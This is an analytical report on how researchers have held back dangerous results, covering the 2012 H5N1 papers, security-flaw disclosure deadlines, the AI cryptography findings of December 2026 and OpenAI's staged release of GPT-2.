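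*The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* notes that the board could only advise and had no legal authority over publication. As long as the journals were willing to wait, it did not need that authority, but it did need a way to get the withheld details to the right people. Flu researchers might want them for vaccine work, and health officials might want to check whether viruses in the wild were changing in similar ways. *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity* describes a plan to give authorised researchers full access, and *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* reports the board chair's assurance that everyone with a legitimate need would get the details.

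No system existed for sharing the redacted details only with people who needed them. Someone would have had to decide who qualified in dozens of countries, check them, send them the details securely and stop them from passing the details on. Officials would also have had to decide how to handle freedom of information requests for the details. In 1940 Gregory Breit could show withheld physics papers to a limited number of researchers because nearly all of them were Americans joining the same war effort. But the people who needed the flu results included health officials in the countries where H5N1 was circulating.

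### Why the board changed its mind

In February 2012 the World Health Organization (WHO) brought together 22 people in Geneva, mostly flu experts, including Fouchier and Kawaoka. They favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay, and thought that a system for sharing the redacted parts could not be ready soon enough. Working on flu may have made many of them more sympathetic to publication. But they also understood that restricting the results could endanger flu surveillance, which depends on poorer countries sending virus samples abroad. Indonesia had stopped sending samples in 2007 because it feared it could not afford the resulting vaccines, and other countries might do the same if the United States shared the full results only with recipients it chose.

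The US board met again on 29 and 30 March to consider revised versions of both papers. Its members questioned the authors, heard from health officials and journal editors, and received a classified briefing. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records that they voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after some scientific clarifications.

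The majority now thought that the papers would not help anyone cause harm in the near term, because the altered viruses did not appear to be both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air. They had also seen new evidence that knowing about particular mutations could improve surveillance, and they worried that redaction would damage international cooperation. But they would have wanted to consider Fouchier's paper again if it had included information that would let someone make a virus with both properties.

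The six dissenters concluded that the same paper was "immediately and directly enabling". They doubted that natural viruses would evolve as the laboratory virus had, and feared that health officials would look for the wrong mutations. They also thought existing surveillance was too slow to catch a highly transmissible virus before it spread, so they did not expect the promised benefits soon.

The votes suggest that the content of the papers mattered, not just pressure on the board. Even the dissenters supported publishing Kawaoka's paper, which used less dangerous strains. The lack of a system for sharing the details selectively probably mattered too. In December the board had hoped to give them only to those who needed them. By March it had no way to do this, so it had to choose between publishing Fouchier's findings and withholding them from everyone. All 18 voting members agreed that a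 system for sharing sensitive results was badly needed.

NIH director Francis Collins accepted the advice on 19 April and said in *Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review* (2012) that the information "must be shared" with those who could use it.

### The Dutch export licence

Even after American approval, the Dutch government held that Fouchier, who worked under Dutch law, needed a licence to send his paper to an American journal, because doing so was an export of sensitive technology. He objected that his work was basic research, which the rules exempted, but he applied and received the licence in late April 2012. *Science* published the paper in June, seven weeks after *Nature* published Kawaoka's.

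A Dutch court ruled in 2013 that Fouchier had needed the licence. An appeal court set that ruling aside in 2015 without deciding whether he had needed it. The Dutch state could therefore have stopped Fouchier's paper, while the American board could only advise against publication. But the Dutch state had no power over Kawaoka's paper, which came from outside its borders, just as the Americans could not have compelled Fouchier.

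### Why the flu researchers' pause lasted longer

On 20 January 2012, about 40 leading flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced that they would stop this kind of experiment for 60 days to give governments and the public time to discuss it. The pause lasted a year, until the researchers announced its end on 23 January 2013. *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* also says a year, while *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates* says more than eight months.

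The 2012 pause on flu research ran to about six times its planned length without any known defection. This makes a fixed end date seem less important than it does in the recombinant DNA case. Both pauses had a visible process that would end them. Biologists in 1974 were waiting for a meeting, and flu researchers in 2012 were waiting for governments to write safety rules. When the flu researchers ended their pause, they said that scientists in countries that had not yet settled their rules, including the United States, should keep waiting.

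The biologists also had a financial reason to wait, because much of the work depended on NIH funding and a laboratory that resumed early might have lost its grant. Few groups had the equipment and permits to do the work anyway. As with the physicists in 1940, it is hard to tell how much of the restraint came from goodwill and how much from the small number of people who had to cooperate.

The leaders of the field also had more control over a pause than over redaction. Fouchier and Kawaoka could stop their own experiments the same day, and there would then be no new results to keep secret. But Fouchier had already spoken in public about his finished results, and colleagues, reviewers and editors had seen the manuscripts. Anyone who read the news knew that the experiment had worked, which is often the most useful thing a rival can learn. Keeping the remaining details secret would have required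 everyone with a copy to cooperate for as long as the danger lasted.

But if the flu researchers had paused before doing the experiments, health officials would not have learned that H5N1 could become transmissible between mammals, a result that even the board in December wanted made public. Redaction was an attempt to publish the warning without the instructions. That was a sensible aim, and it might have succeeded if someone had built the system for sharing the details before there was a paper to redact.

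### From voluntary pauses to conditions on grants

Even before the board changed its mind, the US government had started to oversee research at an earlier stage. A policy released at the end of March 2012 required federal agencies to review the research they funded on 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins for seven types of worrying experiment. The board welcomed this because it believed that officials should identify such problems at the start of a project, not when a manuscript was ready to print. But two years later, Ehrlich (2014) wrote in *H5N1* that there was still no consensus on how to oversee this research.

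In October 2014, after a series of accidents at federal laboratories, the White House stopped new funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible. It asked researchers with other funding to pause voluntarily. The funding pause lasted until December 2017, more than three times as long as the flu researchers' own pause. It ended when the health department introduced a special review for proposals that might create a potential pandemic pathogen, and scientists had no vote on the timing.

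A broader policy, published in May 2024, was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump ordered officials to replace it and to suspend federal funding for dangerous research of this kind until they did. Under the order, an institution that breaks the rules can lose federal life-science grants for up to five years. The order also called for a strategy to cover research done without federal money, which earlier policies had mostly left to voluntary compliance. Federally funded researchers in the United States now work under government conditions, regardless of what scientists agree among themselves.

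Recombinant DNA research had gone the same way, but faster. Biologists kept up the pause by themselves for seven months, and then the NIH took over. In both fields, voluntary restraint worked best as a temporary measure until a funder set rules. Neither case is an example of scientists keeping up a pause for many years on goodwill alone.

### Mirror life, a pause before the work begins

Biologists are now attempting something close to that. In December 2024, 38 scientists writing in *Science* called for nobody to create mirror bacteria. Like gloves, the molecules of life are left- or right-handed. Natural proteins are built from left-handed amino acids, and DNA contains right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. Immune systems recognise many microbes by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to detect a reversed one, and the viruses and other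 organisms that limit ordinary bacteria might be unable to attack it. The scientists feared it could spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop it.

The signers included two Nobel laureates, Jack Szostak and Gregory Winter, and some of the people best placed to do the work. Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota had been working towards a mirror cell before she gave it up. In this respect the call resembles Berg's letter. Its restriction is also fairly narrow, since researchers can still make individual mirror molecules, which may be useful as drugs. The signers also asked funders to say that they will not support the creation of mirror bacteria, and so sought from the beginning the kind of backing that recombinant DNA rules acquired after Asilomar.

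Unlike Berg's letter, the call for restraint on mirror life sets no date or meeting at which the restraint should end. The signers want it to last unless compelling evidence shows that mirror life would not be extraordinarily dangerous. Open-ended restraint is easier to accept for an organism that nobody can make than for experiments already under way, like the ones Curtiss gave up in 1974. The signers estimated that a mirror bacterium was at least ten years off and would take a large investment, so two years without one are very weak evidence that the norm works. The norm will face a harder test if the cost falls far enough for a laboratory outside this group to try, or if research on mirror molecules brings scientists so close that the last step looks small.

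## Why does delayed disclosure of security flaws last?

Security researchers have kept up delayed disclosure for more than twenty years because the delay is short and gives someone time to fix the flaw. The finder gives up little credit by waiting, and a software company that ignores a warning knows the details will come out anyway. The mathematical weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in December 2026 fit these conditions less well than ordinary software flaws do, and better ways of training AI hardly fit them.

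### From full disclosure to a 90-day clock

In coordinated disclosure, whoever finds a flaw privately warns the vendor (the company or project that maintains the product) and sets a deadline, often 90 days away. The vendor reproduces the flaw, then writes, tests and ships a fix, after which the finder publishes the details. If the deadline passes without a fix, the finder may publish anyway.

Researchers arrived at this arrangement after a long dispute. In the early 1990s many of them reported flaws to CERT, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, which told the vendor and usually kept quiet until there was a fix. Critics complained that this gave vendors little reason to hurry. From 1993, impatient people posted full details of flaws to the Bugtraq mailing list, sometimes with working attack code. In 2001 Scott Culp of Microsoft called this practice, known as full disclosure,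 "information anarchy". Its defenders replied that only embarrassment made vendors act.

Deadlines were a compromise that gave vendors time to fix flaws and let researchers publish even if no fix was ready. CERT adopted a 45-day limit in 2000, and Project Zero, a team that Google set up in 2014 to find security flaws, chose 90 days. In January 2015 the team published a Windows flaw two days before Microsoft's scheduled fix, although Microsoft had asked it to wait. Google then added a 14-day grace period for vendors about to release a fix. Since 2021, when a vendor fixes a flaw on time, Project Zero has also waited 30 days after the fix to publish the technical details, so that users can install it.

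Vendors usually meet these deadlines. Of the 376 flaws that Project Zero reported under its standard deadline between 2019 and 2021, vendors had fixed 93 per cent by early 2022. The average time to fix a flaw fell from about 80 days in 2018 to 52 days in 2021, and only one fix in 2021 missed both the deadline and the grace period. The industry as a whole probably does worse, since nearly two-thirds of the flaws were in products from Microsoft, Apple and Google, which can afford large security teams.

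### Why finders wait and vendors act

A finder who waits 90 days runs only a small risk of losing the credit. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation estimated in 2017 that outsiders rediscover about 5.7 per cent of a stock of secret flaws within a year. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, working from public records, put the figure at 15 to 20 per cent. At those rates, somebody else has about a 1.4 to 5 per cent chance of finding a given flaw during a 90-day wait. The vendor normally names the finder when it ships the fix and may pay a reward, and the finder can then give a conference talk about the flaw.

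Delayed disclosure also lasts because security researchers can enforce their agreement with a vendor by threatening to publish, which would expose the vendor's customers if it missed the deadline. In the physicists' case, Joliot's freedom to publish destroyed the agreement in 1939. Vendors would have little reason to take the threat seriously if researchers never carried it out, so Project Zero's strictness over two days in 2015 mattered, even though it may have looked petty to Microsoft.

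Each delay is also more or less a separate agreement between one finder and one vendor. A researcher who publishes too soon harms the users of one product, but other researchers can report other flaws as before.

### How the Meltdown and Spectre embargo leaked

Delayed disclosure is harder to sustain when many companies must fix the flaw. In June 2017 Jann Horn of Project Zero told Intel, AMD and Arm about flaws in their processors, later named Meltdown and Spectre. Modern processors save time by guessing which instructions will come next and running them early. Horn found that these guesses could let a program read memory it should not have been able to access. Other teams independently found both flaws within months.

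Chip makers, operating system developers and cloud companies all had to prepare fixes, so they agreed to say nothing until 9 January 2018, more than seven months after Horn's warning. But Linux developers work in public, and outsiders noticed them rushing through a large change to how the system handles memory, even though it would slow computers down. On 26 December an AMD engineer explained in a public message why AMD's chips did not need the change, and in doing so mentioned the processor's guesses. *The Register*, a technology news site, reported the flaw on 2 January, and the companies published the next day.

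The embargo lasted 216 of its planned 222 days, so most of the repair work was done by then. It ended early because the repairs revealed the flaw.

### More flaws than vendors can fix

AI systems that find flaws are now putting pressure on the length of the delay and making it harder for vendors to fix flaws within it. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, and that more than 99 per cent were still unpatched. People had to check the findings before passing them to maintainers, many of whom are volunteers. Bad findings also take up time. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the data transfer program curl, ended its cash rewards in January 2026 after a flood of worthless AI-written reports.

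A disclosure deadline can quickly become unworkable when flaws are reported faster than a vendor can fix them. Suppose a vendor can fix 20 flaws a month and receives reports of 50. Its backlog grows by 30 a month and reaches 60 after two months. That is three months' work, so every new flaw will miss a 90-day deadline unless the vendor moves it up the queue. Adding staff or using AI to write patches would help, but somebody still has to test the patches and users still have to install them.

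A vendor in this position needs more time, but the same AI systems make waiting more dangerous. If the annual chance of rediscovery rose from 5.7 to 50 per cent, the chance of rediscovery within 90 days would rise from about 1.4 to 16 per cent. Attackers can also use AI to work out what a patch repaired by comparing the program before and after it. The 30 days that Project Zero allows for installation may therefore protect only users who install the patch immediately. A single deadline seems unlikely to suit both problems. Vendors may have to fix the most dangerous flaws much faster and leave minor ones for longer.

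### Proving a result without publishing it

In March 2026, quantum-computing researchers at Google wanted people to believe their warning about elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects websites and Bitcoin payments, without giving attackers the means to act on it. Elliptic-curve cryptography relies on a calculation that is easy to do and extremely hard to reverse. A large enough quantum computer could reverse it, though nobody has built one. Google's group concluded that early machines of this kind could break a key in as little as nine minutes, according to Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026).

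The estimate depended on a very efficient quantum circuit, the sequence of operations a quantum computer would run. The group withheld the circuit from *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026), citing the custom of coordinated disclosure. But no single vendor could repair every system at risk, and Craig Gidney, who worked on the project, doubted that ordinary disclosure could handle a problem that large. The researchers compromised by publishing a zero-knowledge proof, the technique Shamir and his colleagues had proposed for bank cards, to show that they had the circuit without revealing it.

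The group first published a hash of the circuit, a short digital fingerprint that would no longer match if they changed the circuit. They then wrote a program to test the circuit on 9,000 random inputs. It tested point addition on the curve that Bitcoin uses, the step that largely determines the computing resources the attack needs. They ran this program inside software that produces a proof that the program ran correctly, and outsiders can check the proof without seeing the circuit. The attack only needs the circuit to be right on most inputs, and a circuit that failed on one input in a thousand would pass all 9,000 tests only about once in 8,000 attempts.

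This was a sensible answer to the disclosure problem. Symbolic Software (2026) observed that the problem had no good precedent. Someone planning to replace a cryptographic system could take the estimate more seriously, and the hash could later help show who had the circuit first. But the proof covered only the size and accuracy of one part of the attack. The nine-minute figure also depended on assumptions about machines that don't exist yet.

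The proof was also only as reliable as the software behind it. Two weeks later, Trail of Bits used bugs in Google's code to make a false proof of an even better circuit. Google patched the code, and its scientific claims were unaffected.

The secret was never likely to last. Gidney wrote that the team "didn't expect the proofs to survive the year", and described secrets as contagious because keeping one requires keeping another. In April, *Space-Efficient Quantum Algorithm for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms with Resource Estimation* (2026) presented a quantum algorithm for the same mathematical problem and estimated the resources it would need. In its announcement, *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, Google Research invited other researchers to help agree on norms for such cases. Researchers had not agreed on any by the time a more urgent case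 arose.

### The cryptographic findings of December 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI gave outsiders much less to check when they disclosed their findings on 5 December. A zero-knowledge proof would have been more convincing than a bare statement, but the companies would have had to specify what the attack could break, and they were withholding even the names of the algorithms.

Officials had known for months, because the companies began talks with the Trump administration in the summer, according to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and a federal AI standards centre that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. They had not cracked it, but they thought they plausibly could with enough compute. The administration asked them to pause the work, partly because it feared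 China might steal it.

The companies were therefore withholding results and also observing something close to a moratorium on research. The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work* reports that two unnamed sources told Reuters all three had paused. Google's research had nearly stopped in November, and one of the sources said Anthropic's had been on hold since October. VandeHei was less certain that every company had complied.

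On 2 December the government published two notices that were hard to reconcile. In a joint statement with two other agencies, the NSA said that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use, but that these posed no "immediate and widespread threat". In a separate notice, reproduced in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), it called the discoveries and quantum computing together a "significant threat" and told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to resist quantum computers. Both notices could be right if the danger is real but some way off. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technical officer of Britain's cybersecurity agency, similarly called the discovery new and valid but saw no immediate threat, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have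 always existed'* (Constantin, 2026).

Outsiders started narrowing down the secret almost at once. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collected the clues available by 4 December. Matthew Prince, whose company Cloudflare had received a briefing, advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a respected cryptographic library, inferred from the algorithms flagged in the NSA's guidance that the discovery might be an attack on common 256-bit elliptic curves that needs no quantum computer. Bruce Schneier had heard from a source he trusted that one such curve, P-256, was "broken". None of this confirmed what the discovery was, but Valsorda had reasoned much as the people who watched the Linux developers in 2017 did, and he could do so because the government could not tell people what to replace without hinting at what was wrong.

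Officials may have been calm because "broken" has a technical meaning here. The best publicly known attack on P-256 with an ordinary computer takes about 2^128 steps. Cryptographers would call the curve broken if someone found an attack that took 2^100 steps, which is about 270 million times fewer but still far too many for anyone to carry out today.

Investors could not tell whether a break was theoretical or practical. Bitcoin fell by almost 14 per cent on 3 December before recovering part of the loss, according to The Korea Times' *Bitcoin tumbles nearly 14% as encryption alert dents sentiment* (2026). By the afternoon of 5 December it was more than 25 per cent below its price on the eve of the notices, according to figures in The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). Investors were also worried about interest rates that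 week, so the warning may not account for the whole fall. In March, Google's researchers had tried to limit this kind of alarm by specifying which parts of a blockchain were safe, but the December notices gave no such detail.

### How long can the secret last?

As of 7 December, the public part of this restraint is only days old, so it provides very little evidence of how well people keep such secrets. The private part lasted longer. VandeHei reports that a few companies and officials kept the secret for months. The group has since grown to include British officials and other technology companies. Soghoian understands that experts who know the details have sworn secrecy and could lose access to further information if they talk, which would be a real penalty for anyone who studies cryptography.

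Two laboratories found weaknesses separately, which suggests the secret may not last. Suppose four more groups soon have equally strong models, and each has a 30 per cent chance a year of making such a discovery. The chance that at least one succeeds by the end of June 2027, when Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems, is about 56 per cent. With only one such group, it is 19 per cent. The true rate could be higher than 30 per cent a year, because everyone now knows there is something to find. The companies have withheld their discovery dates, which would help outsiders estimate the rate. They also haven't made clear whether they found the same weaknesses. If they found different ones, there are more for a rival to discover.

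The post-quantum standards can fix the flaw, but thousands of organisations have to adopt them, and many will take longer than the two companies. Upgrading also can't protect old messages. The NSA warned in its notice that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later, so the method could remain dangerous long after everyone has upgraded.

The choice of whom to tell first also matters. A software vendor told of a flaw has strong reason to repair it, but the NSA also breaks codes and might prefer to use it. Soghoian points out that only people with access to classified information can say whether the NSA already knew of the weaknesses. He also thinks the government's process for deciding when to disclose flaws probably does not cover attacks on the underlying mathematics. In this case the NSA issued its warning sooner than even the companies expected, which is some evidence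 that it put defence first.

### Goldwasser's case against slowing research

Shafi Goldwasser, who helped invent zero-knowledge proofs and won the 2012 Turing Award, supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing research. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that open attempts to break cryptographic systems make them stronger. It adds that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries, because governments cannot assume that mathematics will stay inside national borders or a few laboratories. Goldwasser co-founded an encryption company, and the article discloses her commercial interest in confidence in cryptography.

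Anthropic and OpenAI cited this argument to defend testing what their models can do. But if the Reuters account is right, they had already paused some of the research at the NSA's request, which is what Goldwasser warned against.

Her argument is strong against a long pause, because an adversary would keep working while defenders learned nothing new about which systems to replace. The argument is weaker against a pause of a few months, because if an adversary finds the attack a year later, defenders can spend that year upgrading. A pause may also help more than she allows if the adversary's quickest route is to steal the work from an American laboratory. How much a pause helps therefore depends on how far ahead the laboratories are, which nobody outside them can judge.

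The NSA is considering rules that go further than its review scheme of the 1980s, which asked authors only for a copy of the paper. The Jerusalem Post reports that the proposed rules could require security clearances for sensitive AI cryptography work, limit what commercial users can do, and give the agency a first look at significant findings. Reuters could not establish whether the rules would be mandatory. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to decide who sees what in this field. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, disagreed, warning in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* (2026) that limits on finding weaknesses could leave Americans more exposed.

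### No vendor and no patch

A researcher who discovers a more efficient way to train AI models, such as one that halves the compute needed, has nobody to warn, because the discovery is not a fault in anyone's product. Other developers who heard about the method would use it. Delaying publication by 90 days would not make the method any less useful to a careless or malicious developer.

The incentives also differ. An honest researcher can do little with a software flaw except report it, but a company can use a training method to save money every day that it stays secret. The threat of publication can push a vendor to repair a flaw, whereas a training method needs no repair, and publishing it would only give it to every competitor. A zero-knowledge proof that the method worked might earn its inventor some credit, but competitors would also learn from it that a cheaper way to train existed.

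Delay could still be useful if people spent the time preparing for what cheaper models would let others do. For example, software companies might fix more flaws before small groups could afford a model that finds them. But the developer would have to predict which abilities the method would make affordable, and for whom. Somebody would also have to decide when defenders were ready, since there would be no patch to show that the danger had passed.

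## What happened when AI researchers tried to hold back their own work?

In the first prominent attempt by AI researchers to hold back work for safety, OpenAI withheld its trained language model GPT-2 in 2019 but published the method behind it. Outsiders put comparable models online within about seven months. Efforts to turn OpenAI's example into a norm mostly asked researchers to write about risks, not to withhold anything. American frontier labs have since stopped publishing many of their core methods, but competition explains this at least as well as safety does. Several Chinese companies still publish theirs.

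### What OpenAI withheld

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that writes text by predicting one word after another, in *Better language models and their implications*. It had trained the model on 8 million web pages. The company feared that people would use GPT-2 to produce misleading news, impersonate others or flood social media with abuse and spam, so it withheld the largest version, which had 1.5 billion parameters, along with the training data and training code. It released a much smaller version and a technical paper describing how it had built the model.

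Experts found little new in the GPT-2 paper. The model was a scaled-up version of OpenAI's previous one, with more than ten times the parameters and ten times the data. On one standard test of word prediction, where lower scores are better, it scored 17.5 against a previous record of 18.3. Shevlane, who interviewed 42 people in the field, quotes a researcher who joked that this 0.8-point improvement had made the model dangerous.

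Anyone who wanted to reproduce the model needed code, data and compute. The data came from public web pages, and Shevlane puts the cost of the compute at $25,000 to $50,000. OpenAI described the method in its paper but withheld the trained model, which was expensive to produce. This kind of restraint can't protect an algorithmic efficiency gain, because the gain is in the published method.

OpenAI's staff knew that others could reproduce GPT-2. A senior employee told Shevlane that they also wanted to change the field's habits early, while doing so still seemed like "a big joke", so that researchers would be ready when it mattered. The staff felt some urgency because Google researchers had listed "generating realistic, long articles" among the exciting uses of a related design in January 2019, and OpenAI expected Google to release such models in the usual way.

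In May OpenAI described its plan as a staged release. It published a version with 355 million parameters that month, one with 774 million in August, and the full model in November. It also shared the larger versions with four research groups, who studied disinformation, extremism, bias and how to detect machine-written text. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) summarises the contract. The groups had to submit any paper to OpenAI 30 days before sending it to a publisher, and OpenAI could block it only on safety grounds. The NSA never got such strict terms from cryptographers under its voluntary scheme, perhaps because it had nothing comparable to offer in return.

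### Who followed OpenAI's lead?

Shevlane describes eight outside efforts to build models like the larger versions of GPT-2 between May and September 2019. Six of them held back their large models, at least for a time. Hugging Face, a company that strongly supported open AI research, said it would not release a bigger model until OpenAI did. AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, thought OpenAI had overestimated the danger but followed its schedule out of respect for colleagues who had thought hard about the question. NVIDIA trained a model more than five times as large and published the code without the trained parameters. Researchers at Facebook and Harvard also kept a large model private, as did a team from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, whose model, Grover, wrote fake news so that they could study how to detect it. Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich, also held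 back his model.

OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*, published on 20 August, described coordination as "difficult, but possible". OpenAI had talked to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and nobody had yet released a full-sized version. Two days later Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, graduate students at Brown University, released one. It performed slightly worse than OpenAI's largest model but better than the second largest. In September the software company Salesforce released a model with 1.6 billion parameters that was easier to steer than GPT-2.

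Six of the eight outside groups had held back, but the other two were enough to end the restraint. Shevlane estimates that OpenAI's decision delayed malicious users' access to a comparable model by about four to seven months. OpenAI kept its own largest model private for nearly nine months, but anyone could download the Brown version for the last two and a half.

The two groups that released their models had not talked to OpenAI's policy team. Gokaslan and Cohen had emailed some of the GPT-2 researchers for technical advice but got no reply. They had originally wanted to study GPT-2 but could not get access. The Grover team built its own model partly because OpenAI had offered the team only limited access. OpenAI's secrecy gave some researchers a reason to replicate GPT-2, which they might not have done if they could have studied the original.

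Google made copying much cheaper. Its cloud service gave Leahy about $43,000 of free computing and the Brown students about $500,000, most of which they said they wasted. According to Gokaslan, Google wanted researchers to publish work that ran on its own chips, because anyone who built on that work would then have to pay to use the chips. After Leahy's project attracted attention, the Google team asked the Brown students to release theirs quietly. A few months later, other Google researchers decided to withhold a large chatbot because of its risks. It is hard to say whether Google was taking part in the restraint.

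Companies could still enforce restraint more easily than universities. They reviewed papers before publication, employed people to guard against bad publicity, and could order researchers to comply. A European PhD student imagined a company telling its staff, "I'm paying you $200,000 a year, this is the least you can do". But companies were only part of the field. At one major machine learning conference in 2020, the accepted papers came from nearly 500 organisations, and 54 per cent had only academic authors.

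### Why Connor Leahy changed his mind

In June 2019 Leahy announced that he had copied the largest GPT-2 and would release it on 1 July unless someone persuaded him not to. He had assumed that OpenAI was hoarding information out of greed, and the secrecy had made the project more appealing to him. He had never worked with this type of model before and spent about 200 hours on the project.

Leahy emailed OpenAI and was talking to its staff by the next day. Jack Clark, who ran the policy team, explained in more detail how propagandists might use the model. This made Leahy take the danger more seriously, but he still leaned towards release. Then he spoke to Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose work he admired. Shlegeris did not think releasing GPT-2 would do much harm, but he argued that laboratories would one day build far more dangerous systems and would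 need time to check them, so the field should get used to allowing that time. Leahy agreed immediately and kept his copy private.

Leahy's decision to withhold his copy had no practical effect, because it turned out to be weaker than even the smallest model OpenAI had released. People argued about his motives in a LessWrong discussion named after his post, *The Hacker Learns to Trust*. One commenter thought he had found the most flattering way out of an embarrassing failure. Another replied that Leahy had invited criticism from the start and answered it carefully. He may have had both motives, so the episode is weak evidence of what someone with a working copy would have done.

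Leahy's case does suggest that it matters who asks for restraint. Joliot had only cables from refugees whose standing he doubted, whereas Leahy had a long, friendly conversation with people at OpenAI, whose work he had copied, and then one with Shlegeris, a researcher he trusted. Leahy had also announced a deadline, which gave them time to reach him, and Shlegeris confirmed that he would not have got in touch otherwise. But OpenAI couldn't talk to people whose projects it didn't know about, such as the one at Brown.

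### The case against withholding GPT-2

Language researchers were mostly hostile to OpenAI's decision, according to *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019). Many said that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was looking for publicity. In tweets collected by Packt Hub, Anima Anandkumar, a prominent machine learning researcher, accused OpenAI of spreading fear and obstructing science.

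Shevlane explains that a warning easily sounds like a boast because a laboratory that calls its model dangerous is usually also saying that the model can do something new, and scientists get credit for new results. University researchers already thought that company laboratories took too much of the credit. OpenAI could hardly describe the risk without seeming to claim a breakthrough. Physicists in 1940 didn't have this problem, because Breit's committee kept papers out of print without announcing what was in them.

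In The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019), Hugh Zhang accepted secrecy for technologies that cause physical destruction, such as nuclear weapons, but argued that technologies that deceive people lose much of their power once everyone knows about them. Stalin could erase his enemies from photographs because few people knew photographs could be altered, whereas Photoshop did much less damage because everyone had heard of it. Zhang also thought researchers needed open models to check one another's claims and build on them quickly.

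The comparison with Photoshop is a good argument for telling people what GPT-2 could do, which OpenAI did by publishing samples, but a weaker one for giving everyone the model, since people can learn to distrust machine-written text without running the software. Zhang's position was close to OpenAI's. He was willing to accept a short delay for some deceptive technologies and wanted OpenAI to commit to a release date. *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, a reply in the same magazine, The Gradient, argued that fake media had never been so easy to make and that laboratories had to consider misuse before releasing models.

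### What OpenAI concluded

*GPT-2 1.5B release* explains why OpenAI released the full model. People surveyed by Cornell researchers rated the credibility of its writing at 6.91 out of 10, barely above the 6.72 for the version already public. OpenAI had also seen no strong evidence of misuse. But its partners had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda, and its own detector caught about 95 per cent of the full model's output, a rate OpenAI considered too low to rely on.

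The lack of misuse suggests that OpenAI had overestimated the immediate danger, at least from amateurs. Solaiman and colleagues had watched public forums and found people who discussed misuse but lacked the skill to carry it out. They admitted they could easily have missed a government or a sophisticated criminal group. A senior OpenAI employee told Shevlane that the spread of similar models had contributed to the decision to release.

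Solaiman and colleagues also wrote that laboratories knew little about each other's work. Before the announcement, OpenAI did not know whether or when others would publish similar systems, and afterwards it usually could not find out how far efforts to copy its system had got. Joliot had misjudged his rivals for much the same reason. Solaiman and colleagues recommended that laboratories create ways to discuss unpublished work, although they recognised that companies had legitimate reasons for keeping it private.

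Cheaper training would soon have made OpenAI's secrecy pointless in any case. By June 2024, training a model in GPT-2's class cost around $20, according to *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024). That price is probably for the smallest version, but a month later Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, reproduced the full-sized model for $672. Shevlane's estimate for 2019 was 37 to 74 times higher. Better chips and better methods each account for part of the fall, so a laboratory that withholds a model but publishes efficiency gains is helping others to rebuild it.

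### Attempts to create a norm

OpenAI hoped that other organisations would develop its experiment into a shared practice. In *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms*, published in October 2019, Crootof credited the experiment with starting a much-needed conversation but found no agreement on what AI researchers owed the public when they published. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include the large AI companies, made the main effort to reach an agreement. In March 2019 it had held a dinner with OpenAI, where researchers and managers discussed whether companies should check papers for malicious uses before publishing them, but did not agree. Shevlane reports that one senior manager left keen to add such a check to a major laboratory's review process.

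Two years later, the project produced a white paper, Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021). It recommended that researchers discuss the possible consequences of their work, that research leaders consider those consequences earlier, and that conferences set up a separate review for risky papers. Partnership on AI admitted that the field had not reached a consensus. Some of the people it consulted thought the consequences were not their responsibility, and those who were concerned about them disagreed about what to do.

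The Partnership could not enforce its recommendations, which were mostly about disclosure. It even asked researchers to report how much compute they had used, which would make efficiency gains easier to recognise. Solaiman and colleagues list Salesforce's decision to publish its large model among the early trials of the Partnership's approach. Salesforce discussed the risks with the Partnership's staff and wrote about them at length, then released a model larger than the one OpenAI was still withholding. A norm of thinking carefully before publication can therefore work as intended without slowing anything down.

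The Partnership on AI foresaw several of the difficulties with real restraint, including lost credit and the use of safety as a pretext. It also warned that if a company delayed a system to make it safer, a competitor might launch a similar one first.

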